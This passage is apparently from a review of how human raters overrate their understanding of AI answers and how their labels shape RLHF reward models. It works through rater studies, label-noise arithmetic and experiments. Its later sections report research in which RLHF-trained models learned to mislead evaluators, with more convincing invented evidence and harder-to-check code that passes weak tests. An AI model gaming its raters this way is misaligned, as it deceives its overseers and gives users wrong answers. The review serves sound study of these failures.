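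In one study, college students rated their understanding of eight events in Colombian history, such as the creation of the FARC guerrilla group, and then explained one of them. Some explained an event that earlier participants had considered more desirable to know about, and others explained one considered less desirable to know about. To make careful thought harder, the researchers gave half of the students only four seconds for each initial rating, while they also had to remember a pattern of four squares and two nonsense syllables. The other students had a simpler pattern and no time limit.

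The 255 students in the analysis lowered their ratings by an average of 0.99 points, or 0.66 standard deviations, after explaining. The desirability of the topic and the memory load did not significantly affect the size of the drop, either separately or in combination.

These null results don't rule out either cause. Students who explained the supposedly desirable topics rated their desirability at 4.76, compared with 4.26 in the other group. This difference was smaller than in the earlier research, so the experiment was a weak test of social pressure. The rating drop was about a third of a point larger under high load, which narrowly missed significance. Students in the low-load group also had something to remember, so the difference in load may have been too small.

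When Gaviria and Corredor explored the data further, they found that students who did worse on the memory tasks had larger rating drops, whichever group they were in. Perhaps people rely more on crude cues when they have little attention to spare. Students who didn't concentrate on the patterns may also not have concentrated on their ratings. Students who had taken courses in national history had drops about half a point smaller. But the researchers measured only felt understanding, so the smaller drop doesn't prove these students judged themselves more accurately.

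Raters often work quickly, and some have a reputation to protect. A rater hired as a biologist, for example, is implicitly expected to understand vaccines. Gaviria and Corredor cite earlier evidence that people overestimate their knowledge more when they are told that a topic belongs to their area of expertise. An AI answer that presents a difficult topic as simple may add to the pressure, since few people like to admit that they couldn't follow an explanation written for beginners.

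### Explanations of a model's decisions

Chromik and colleagues tested whether AI explanations produce an illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants imagined lending money through an online platform, where an AI model predicted how likely each borrower was to default. A table listed 16 loan requests, with red or blue shading to show how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%.

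The researchers calculated the shading with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction into contributions from each fact that went into it. The contributions add up to the prediction for that borrower. They don't show the interactions between facts that might make having dependents matter a great deal for one borrower and hardly at all for another.

A moderator supervised 40 participants, and another 107 took part online. They repeatedly rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

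| When participants rated their understanding | Supervised | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict what the model would do | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The predictions tested how well participants actually understood. Out of eight questions, the supervised participants got 2.85 right on average and the online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups had learned something, but not much, even though they had rated their understanding above the middle of the scale.

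Writing an explanation significantly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only in the supervised group. The online participants spent about four minutes less writing, and may not have tried hard enough to notice what they couldn't explain. The test itself lowered neither group's ratings, even though most of their answers were wrong. The online participants' ratings fell significantly only after they saw their results. Many human feedback raters never find out which of their labels were wrong.

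We don't know whether the explanations improved people's predictions, because everyone explored them before taking the test. A shaded table is also quite different from a paragraph about vaccines.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts that describe how AI models make decisions, both with and without a prose explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanations, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a 5-point scale, and trust in the models' predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The increase in trust was almost entirely associated with the increase in felt understanding.

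Truss and colleagues suggest that the text may have helped people understand the charts or may have created an illusion of understanding. They didn't test comprehension, so we can't determine which from their results. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with an explanation, not a significant difference, so they may have skimmed the text or looked less closely at the chart. Some of the extra trust may also have been justified. In one explanation, people read that a similar chart had helped factory inspectors catch more defects, which is a reason to trust the system even without understanding it.

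### Judging scores and answers

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT. The participants scored 12.98 on average but estimated that they had scored 16.50. An earlier sample of people who worked without AI averaged 9.45, and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, averaged 13.65 on its own.

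Most of participants' overestimate of their own performance was there before they started using ChatGPT in the study. Before seeing any of the 20 problems, they expected to solve 15.96 with ChatGPT's help. Afterwards, they guessed that ChatGPT would have solved 17.74 by itself, about four too many. So they may mainly have overrated ChatGPT rather than themselves. The same optimism would have been harmless with a model that solved 19 of the problems.

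Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. It averaged 82 out of 100 for answers that were right and 77 for answers that were wrong. Fernandes and colleagues summarize how well confidence separated the two with a measure called AUC:

AUC = P(confidence in a right answer > confidence in a wrong answer)

This measure is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The average was 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. People with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

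A second experiment with 452 people, which included a group without AI and paid participants for judging themselves accurately, produced the same pattern. The scores measure how well a person and ChatGPT performed together, so they don't quite show what the person understood. Someone who pasted each problem into ChatGPT and copied the reply could get 13 right without understanding any of them.

Other research suggests that using AI doesn't always make people overrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and on average they guessed too low. Those who had practiced without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points out of 6, compared with 0.53 points for those who had practiced with AI and no other support. The differences between groups were not significant.

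In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to a rater's. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. The multiple-choice questions covered subjects such as physics and world history, and most participants didn't know enough to answer them unaided.

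People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. As a result, GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right and PaLM 2 only 50%, so someone with a fair idea of how well these models usually did would still have guessed too high.

The choice of questions doesn't so easily explain why people failed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their judgments had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions, so those probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that their explanations didn't convey. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging answers about it.

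In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the answers. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident that an answer was right when the text was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without an explanation.

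Participants probably treated length as a sign that the model knew what it was talking about. Fluency alone doesn't explain the effect of length, because a long explanation takes more effort to read than a bare answer. Steyvers and colleagues did not ask participants how well they understood the explanations or test their understanding, so the results don't show that people felt they understood the longer ones better.

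### Whether it matters that an AI wrote the text

A well-written encyclopedia article is also fluent, convenient and full of technical terms. If AI answers mislead people only in the ways that any good prose does, the problem predates AI.

*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint, describes an experiment in which 102 university students received four questions. One group asked a customized version of ChatGPT, which returned answers the researchers had prepared. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received no text. Students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote their explanations and then rated them.

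The gap between students' predictions and their later ratings of their own understanding was largest in the ChatGPT group. According to human coders and measures of the text, that group also wrote less accurate explanations than students who had received the same texts directly.

The large gap could mean that asking ChatGPT inflated students' predictions, or that the students noticed afterwards that their explanations were poor and rated them accordingly. Each group had only roughly 34 students, so the result needs a larger replication. Both groups read the same words, so the wording can't explain the difference between them. Unless the difference was due to chance, something about asking the chatbot must have caused it.

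Search engines seem to have a similar effect. In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) found that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Getting information by asking for it may therefore inflate confidence whether or not an AI is involved.

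This would be mildly good news for paid raters, who compare two answers to another person's question and so are more like the students who received the texts directly. Visitors to Arena write their own questions, which makes them more like the students who asked ChatGPT.

There is also some evidence against the idea that AI text simply makes people feel more knowledgeable. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes experiments in which people learned about a topic from an AI summary or from ordinary search results and then wrote advice about it. In one experiment, both groups used Google to learn about healthy living, but only one group got an AI overview. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that people who relied on AI summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned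 fewer new things. However, someone can learn few new facts and still feel that they have understood the main point.

None of these experiments compared human and AI explanations that were equally accurate and well written. Even if both kinds felt equally clear, the feeling could be a worse guide to AI answers. A person who doesn't understand vaccines will often write a vague or clumsy explanation of them, so clear prose from a person is some evidence of knowledge. An AI model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. A reader who has learned from years of human writing to associate clarity with knowledge would trust answer B too much.

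## How raters judge answers they only partly understand

If a rater overestimates how well she understands an answer, the mistake affects training only if it changes her label. This could happen when she reads the two answers, judges how well she understands them, decides whether to look anything up, chooses between them, or, in some tasks, gives a reason. Researchers have studied each of these steps, mostly with people paid to judge AI output, which is much closer to the real job than rating one's own understanding of zippers. But they recorded what raters did and seldom asked how well raters thought they understood the answers, so the illusion's role at each step is an inference.

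### Reading

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied what raters read before choosing between two AI answers. They blurred the text and had 300 raters uncover it with the mouse, each comparing ten pairs. Raters seldom skipped words near the start of an answer but skipped more toward the end, particularly in the answer they later rejected. They reread some of the text in about half of the comparisons, returning to the answer they chose 38.4% of the time and the one they rejected 25.4% of the time. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters may be confirming that their choice is good rather than checking that the alternative is worse.

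In the vaccine pair, Answer A doesn't mention memory cells until its third sentence, and B's plainest error, the claim that the antibodies are still circulating years later, comes in its last. A rater who feels she understands after two sentences may never reach either. If she then rereads B to confirm her choice, it will seem as clear as before.

Skipping is sometimes reasonable, because a few lines can show that an answer is hopeless. Raters who agreed with each other read about the same share of the words as raters who disagreed. This is only mildly reassuring, because two raters who both stop reading before the part about memory cells will also agree. The blurred text slowed people down and may have encouraged skipping. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used eye tracking instead of blurring, and their 24 participants also read preferred and rejected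 answers differently.

### Answers that sound sure of themselves

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested whether tone affects what raters believe. They gave AI models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully marked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

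The crowdworkers reported factual errors less often than the researchers did, and the gap grew from 5.3 percentage points for cautious answers to 16.2 for answers in the models' normal tone and 22.3 for assertive ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in the normal ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

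Simple wording had a weaker effect in the same direction. The crowdworkers missed more errors in answers written in simple words (a gap of 19.8 points) than in answers full of technical terms (14.3 points). This fits the idea that errors are harder to notice in text that is easy to read, although the simple answers also contained more errors.

An overall impression can also affect judgments that should be independent of it. Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge facts in absolute terms. A pleasant feeling of having understood an answer could plausibly lead raters to see fewer errors, if a bad impression leads them to see extra ones.

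There are two reasons to interpret the experiment cautiously. The researchers knew what they were testing when they marked the errors, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. An assertive tone might also make raters trust an answer without making them feel they understand it, as a patient can trust a confident surgeon without following the details. The experiment measured missed errors, which could result from either misplaced trust or a false sense of understanding.

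The models in this experiment are old, but the problem persists. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested native speakers of several languages and found overreliance in every language, though the pattern varied. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI tools may make fewer things up now but still present wrong answers in polished, very confident language.

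### Checking, or not

The illusion is probably most harmful here, because a rater who feels she has understood B won't look up memory cells. Looking things up is the main way a layperson could get the label right.

Raters don't always have time to check answers. In 2023, Google's raters had between 60 seconds and several minutes for each task when assessing its chatbot Bard, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. One complained of having to fit three hours of research into a 60-second task.

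Raters cannot always decline to judge answers they only partly understand. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes guidance from December 2024 that reportedly told contractors not to skip prompts requiring specialized knowledge. They were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about the rest. This instruction is sensible for raters who know which parts they understand, but a rater with an illusion of explanatory depth would also rate parts they only think they understand, without adding a note about them.

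Google says that such ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", as quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). If so, mistaken ratings would mainly distort Google's estimate of how good its models are.

Seeing an AI answer may make people less willing to admit ignorance. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by Valerio Capraro and others in which AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The participants were taking advice rather than grading it, and a rater whose job is to find fault might be more careful.

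Even a long check of an answer can fail. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew the model was usually but not always right.

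The research increased participants' confidence in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Participants answered 73% to 74% of the questions correctly. The model had answered 75% correctly, so they would have done at least as well by always agreeing with it.

Some participants' comments help explain this. One, who had found nothing that specifically disputed a wrong answer about a medical condition, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if you would have recognized one, so this person may have overrated their ability to check. Another participant admitted to understanding only parts of a legal question and sided with the AI because they thought it was usually right. That person was also wrong, but knew their understanding was limited.

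People also skip checks that require no special understanding. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people review greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. When participants had to correct any error they flagged, they tended to accept more wrong figures. People with favorable attitudes toward AI missed more errors, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Comparing a number with a table is tedious but easy to understand, so effort and trust seem to explain these mistakes better than an illusion of explanatory depth does.

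### Choosing

A rater who notices an error must still decide how much it matters. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, and another group score the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did misstating information from the request, such as a news article the model was supposed to summarize.

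Factual errors may have had a low weight partly because the people who gave the scores didn't notice the errors that the first group marked. Refusals are much easier to notice. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors. Raters may also mind a refusal more than a factual error.

Votes on answers to research questions also seem to depend heavily on what is easy to see. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that a difference in length changed an answer's estimated win rate by 21.4 percentage points, while differences in content had no significant effect. The researchers could only represent content in a simplified way, so they may have missed aspects of it that influenced voters. Voters did penalize answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, which takes some care to notice but doesn't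 require understanding the cited research.

Agreement between raters does not guarantee a correct label, so a developer who has several people label each pair and trusts the pairs on which they agree can still miss bad choices. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 2,885 pairs for which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and two experts did too. The crowdworkers and the experts chose opposite winners for 9.2% of these pairs.

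Luck could account for some of these reversals. If all four people had chosen at random, both groups would have agreed internally a quarter of the time, and in half of those cases they would have chosen opposite winners. Jha also had no independent record of which answers were better. The experts may have seen errors the crowdworkers missed, or the two groups may have wanted different things from an answer.

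### Giving reasons for a choice

Some rating tasks ask people to justify their choice, but a justification may not show that they understood what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when they are justifying an answer they had not chosen. The experiment adapts a method from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched their choice. In the original version, people picked the more attractive of two faces, received the other photograph, and often explained why they had preferred it.

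Wu asked 50 people recruited online to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. For some pairs, a new page then showed one answer, labeled as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

AI models sorted the justifications by which answer they drew on, and Wu checked the results by hand.

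| What the justification drew on | Share of the 200 swaps |
| --- | --- |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer that had replaced it | 21.0% |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |
| The person reported the swap | 9.0% |

In one example, a participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for giving specific and accurate information.

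The main figure probably overstates how unaware participants were of the swaps. In about a third of the cases, they gave reasons that fit their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about it. Nine people never objected to a swap during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterward. They may have noticed the swaps but assumed the website had made a mistake.

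The setup also made swaps hard to catch. Participants could no longer see the original pair or whether they had clicked A or B, whereas professional rating sites often keep both answers on the screen. Many of the pairs may have been hard to choose between, since participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The experiment included only 50 people, none of them recruited as professional raters, so we can't use it to estimate how often this would happen in a company's rating program.

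Missing a swap is a failure of memory or attention, not an illusion of explanatory depth. A biologist could understand both vaccine answers, choose A, and then absentmindedly write a sentence praising B. Wu didn't compare how well people thought they understood the answers with how well they did. The Lucifer example comes closer to the illusion, because the participant called a wrong answer accurate with the answer in front of them, but it is a single case chosen as an illustration.

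The experiment gives a reason not to take justifications at face value. A rater could praise B for its clarity and its helpful comparison without saying anything about how immunity works. She might even become surer of her choice, since Crawford and Ruscio found that people held political beliefs more strongly after justifying them. She would probably have to explain the mechanism to discover that she doesn't understand B.

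### Raters with no real preference

A rater can also submit a bad label because she has no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI answers, and PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

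These are extreme cases, but smaller inconsistencies were common. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points for about 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. Inattention can't easily explain all of this, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent raters had rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average.

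The new verdicts were not necessarily right. Someone who considers almost everything extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent on a scale that stops at 100, which could explain part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. But the result suggests that verdicts on harm can depend heavily on whose ratings a developer keeps.

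Having no real preference and overrating one's understanding should leave different signs.

| Situation | Rater with no real preference | Rater who overrates her understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She sees the same pair a week later | Often chooses differently | Usually makes the same choice |
| She can answer "I don't know" | Has a reason to use it | Sees no need for it |
| She has to explain the mechanism | May do well or badly | Does worse than she expected |

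The two faults also affect a majority vote differently. Suppose that 100 people judge the vaccine pair, and 40 of them know about memory cells and choose A. If the other 60 know they are lost and guess, about 30 of them will choose A, and A will win by roughly 70 to 30. If the training camp comparison in B convinces all 60 that they understand immunity, and they choose B, then B will win by 60 to 40. Adding raters would make the first result more reliable, but it would only make the second, mistaken result look more certain.

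Real raters won't divide this neatly. The inconsistent raters in PluriHarms leaned toward lower harm ratings, so their errors didn't fully cancel out. A rater may also choose B today because it feels clear, then choose A next week because that feeling has worn off, which would combine both faults. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a rater has understood the task. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency test even if the developer meant something else.

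### Where the illusion should be strongest and weakest

Nobody has measured how the illusion in raters varies across different kinds of task, so any ranking of tasks by its strength is a prediction. The illusion should be strongest where an answer can be easy to follow but wrong about something the rater can't see, and weakest where the rater can check the answer directly against something she knows or can look up.

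The illusion of explanatory depth should be among the strongest for causal explanations, such as the vaccine answers. They resemble the explanations of devices in the original experiments, and readers can't easily tell when they are complete.

Raters who judge code by reading it probably also overestimate how well they understand it. A rater can follow every line of a program and still not foresee what it will do with an empty file or two users at once. If she can run the program, a failed test may quickly correct her overconfidence, as poor test results did for the online participants in the lending experiment by Chromik and colleagues. But seeing the program pass a few easy tests could make her too confident.

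A scientific argument can mislead a rater in much the same way. She may follow each step from the data to the conclusion without knowing that the researchers needed a control group or that a rival theory predicts the same result. The votes on research answers depended on length and visible citation errors, which is consistent with this prediction, but nobody tested whether those voters overrated their understanding.

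The illusion should be weaker for simple facts. People usually know whether they know the capital of Peru, and if they don't, they can look it up. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) had 503 people judge whether news headlines were accurate. The more confident people were in a particular judgment, the more likely it was to be right, but greater confidence in their general ability predicted less accurate judgments.

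A weak illusion doesn't make raters accurate, however. A rater who has never heard of a treaty may be fully aware that they have no idea when the parties signed it.

Format should be even easier to judge. If the user asked for five bullet points, a rater can count them, and there is no hidden mechanism to misunderstand.

Judging tone is probably one of these easier tasks, but less clearly. A rater's own reaction is relevant evidence of whether a reply sounds kind, but she can still miss something a trained person would notice. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that in 48% of the conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. But the 48% counts any conversation in which even one crowdworker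 differed from the experts, so it is weak evidence of how often a typical crowdworker was wrong, or whether those who were wrong felt sure.

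## What overconfident ratings do to the trained model

One rater who mistakenly picks the worse answer hardly changes a trained model, because a reward model learns from thousands of labels. The damage depends on how many raters make the same mistake about the same kind of answer. No published experiment seems to have traced an illusion of explanatory depth from raters to a trained model. But simple arithmetic shows what the illusion could do to a model, and experiments on wrong labels and misleading answers give some idea of how likely that is.

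### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose a developer collects labels on many pairs like the vaccine answers, each with a correct but plain answer and a wrong but polished one. Raters who understand the subject pick the correct answer 95% of the time. The other raters tend to be misled by the polish and pick the correct answer only 30% of the time. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured them on real raters.

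If u is the share of raters who understand, the share of correct labels is

p = 0.95u + 0.30(1 − u)

With 60% of raters understanding, p is 0.57 + 0.12, or 0.69.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, training settles when the reward model's predicted probability equals the share of correct labels. The gap between the two scores is then

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.69, the gap is ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.80, so the correct answer still scores higher. If only 20% of raters understand, p falls to 0.43 and the gap to about −0.28, so the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. In this example, the reversal happens when the share of raters who understand falls below about 31%.

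| Raters who understand | Correct labels | Learned score gap | Chance that a majority of five is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 | over 99% |
| 60% | 69% | 0.80 | 82% |
| 20% | 43% | −0.28 | 37% |

The last column assumes the five raters judge independently. In the 20% case, if the developer trained on majority votes instead of individual labels, the gap would grow from −0.28 to about −0.53.

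The last step of RLHF can magnify even a small gap like −0.28. If training runs to its theoretical end, the model's odds of giving the correct answer rather than the wrong polished one are its original odds times e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model originally gave both kinds of answer equally often, it would end up giving the wrong polished answer about 17 times as often as the correct one. With a gap of 0.80, it would favor the correct answer by almost 3,000 to 1. Developers normally stop well before this limit, but it shows why the sign of the gap can matter more than its size.

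The developer might not notice the problem. If they checked reward models against new labels from the same group of raters, one that always chose the polished but wrong answer would match 57% of the labels. One that always chose the correct answer would match only 43%, so the developer would probably keep the worse model.

Real training data is more varied than this. The raters might understand most other subjects, where the polished answer might usually be correct. The reward model could then learn to reward accuracy from the other pairs and apply that to immunology, or learn to reward polish from the immunology pairs and apply that everywhere else. We can't tell from the arithmetic which would happen.

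### What the illusion adds to ignorance

The illusion doesn't account for all of the 43% in the example, since the 80% of raters who didn't understand the subject would have struggled even if they had known they didn't understand it. To separate the effect of the illusion from the effect of not understanding, suppose the developer has 100 raters, 20 of whom understand the subject, and lets them skip any pair they don't understand.

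If the other 80 raters all realize they don't understand the pair, they skip it. The remaining 20 raters label it, and 19 of them (95%) are correct.

Now suppose raters recognize only a quarter of their gaps in understanding. Of the 80 who don't understand the pair, 20 skip it and 60 label it anyway, 18 of them correctly. The raters who do understand it add 19 correct labels, so 37 of the 80 labels are correct, or about 46%.

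The raters know the same amount about vaccines in both cases and differ only in how often they notice what they don't know, so the illusion accounts for the difference between 95% and 46%. It also determines which answer the reward model scores higher, since the learned reward gap is 2.94 in the first case and −0.15 in the second. Raters would have to recognize about 44% of the gaps in their knowledge before half the labels were correct.

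The developer gets better labels but fewer of them, since only a fifth of the raters supply one. I also assume that raters who understand never skip a pair out of modesty.

Noticing a gap in their understanding would help even if raters still had to choose an answer. If all 80 guessed instead of choosing the more polished answer, 59% of the labels would be correct, which is enough for the reward model to score the correct answer higher.

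### How reward models respond to wrong labels

Wu's paper, which includes the experiment where people justified answers they had not chosen, also tests how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. The training data was 160,800 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic, each labeled with the answer a person preferred. Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 2 billion. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

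The strength of the reward signal was the average difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this difference in the smaller model, and reversing 32.6% halved it in the larger one. Accuracy, or how often a reward model scores the preferred answer higher, hardly changed at first. With 10% of labels reversed, it fell by 0.9 percentage points, even though the smaller model had changed its preference on about 11% of the pairs. Most of these changes must have offset one another.

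The formula for the score gap helps explain why accuracy is so insensitive to wrong labels. If everyone agrees on a pair and a computer then reverses 10% of the labels, the best gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With 30% reversed, it is about 0.85. The gap shrinks, but accuracy depends only on its sign, which doesn't reverse unless more than half the labels are wrong.

If halving the signal only halved every difference in score, the reward model would still rank all answers in the same order. To check whether wrong labels also made the ranking worse, Wu had an AI model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, picked the answer to each prompt that a corrupted reward model scored highest, and graded that answer with the uncorrupted reward model. The more labels had been wrong in training, the less this selection improved the answers. When 50% of the labels were wrong, it was no better than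 picking at random.

The corrupted reward models still gave their chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. The correlation between score and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

Errors on close pairs did the most damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score differences, the signal almost disappeared in both models, but it stayed mostly intact when the 30% with the largest differences were reversed. Wu argues that a judge's preference is also easiest to manipulate on close pairs, which would make real errors worse than random ones. This may not apply to the illusion of explanatory depth, because a pair can get similar scores from a reward model without feeling close to a rater. Someone who finds B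 convincing probably thinks the vaccine pair is easy.

The wrong labels in this experiment came from a computer reversing them, not from raters misunderstanding the answers. Raters with an illusion of understanding would make their errors on particular kinds of answers, so developers shouldn't treat 16% or 33% as a safe limit. If 5% of labels were wrong but nearly all of the errors concerned immunology, the reward model could score wrong answers about immunology above correct ones while its overall accuracy looked fine. The original labels were also an imperfect standard, since the participants in the human experiment agreed with them only slightly more often than chance.

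### Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

If a reward model has learned to value what convinces raters, training against it might produce answers that convince raters even when the answers are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, hired through the freelancing site Upwork. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the passage.

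In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. For both tasks, Wen and colleagues first dismissed people who did badly in a trial, including some who simply agreed with the model.

Raters stated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as acceptance. They paid more for correct judgments and deliberately discouraged the 50% option. When judging programs, a rater who chose 50% earned $2, while one who chose 25% or 75% earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong. Raters who knew they were unsure therefore had a financial reason to hide it, and Wen and colleagues warn against reading the answers as true probabilities.

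One version of the question-answering model learned from a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another learned from a reward model based on votes from Arena. The programming task had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

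In all three settings, raters approved of the model's output more often after RLHF, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the output was hardly more likely to be correct. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct, rose sharply.

| Setting | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
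| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after RLHF, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. On questions, they also accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. On programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know that code often contains bugs they haven't found.

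The models seem to have misled people in different ways on the two tasks. Before RLHF, when the question-answering model was wrong, it sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. A rater could follow such an argument and feel she understood why the answer was right, much as with the training camp in answer B.

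The programs became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer small, separate functions. Raters who couldn't follow a program relied on their own tests instead, and wrong programs often passed them. One rater was 100% sure a program was correct after it passed all four of her tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set. She was overconfident, but mainly about what four tests could prove. An illusion of explanatory depth would require her to think she understood the program, and Wen and colleagues didn't ask raters how well they understood anything.

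A further experiment tested whether the flawed rewards were to blame by training models with a reward for actually being correct. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less.

### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first published in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the original paper's training setup was too unrealistic to show what ordinary RLHF does. They had planned to build on the experiment but found problems in its code.

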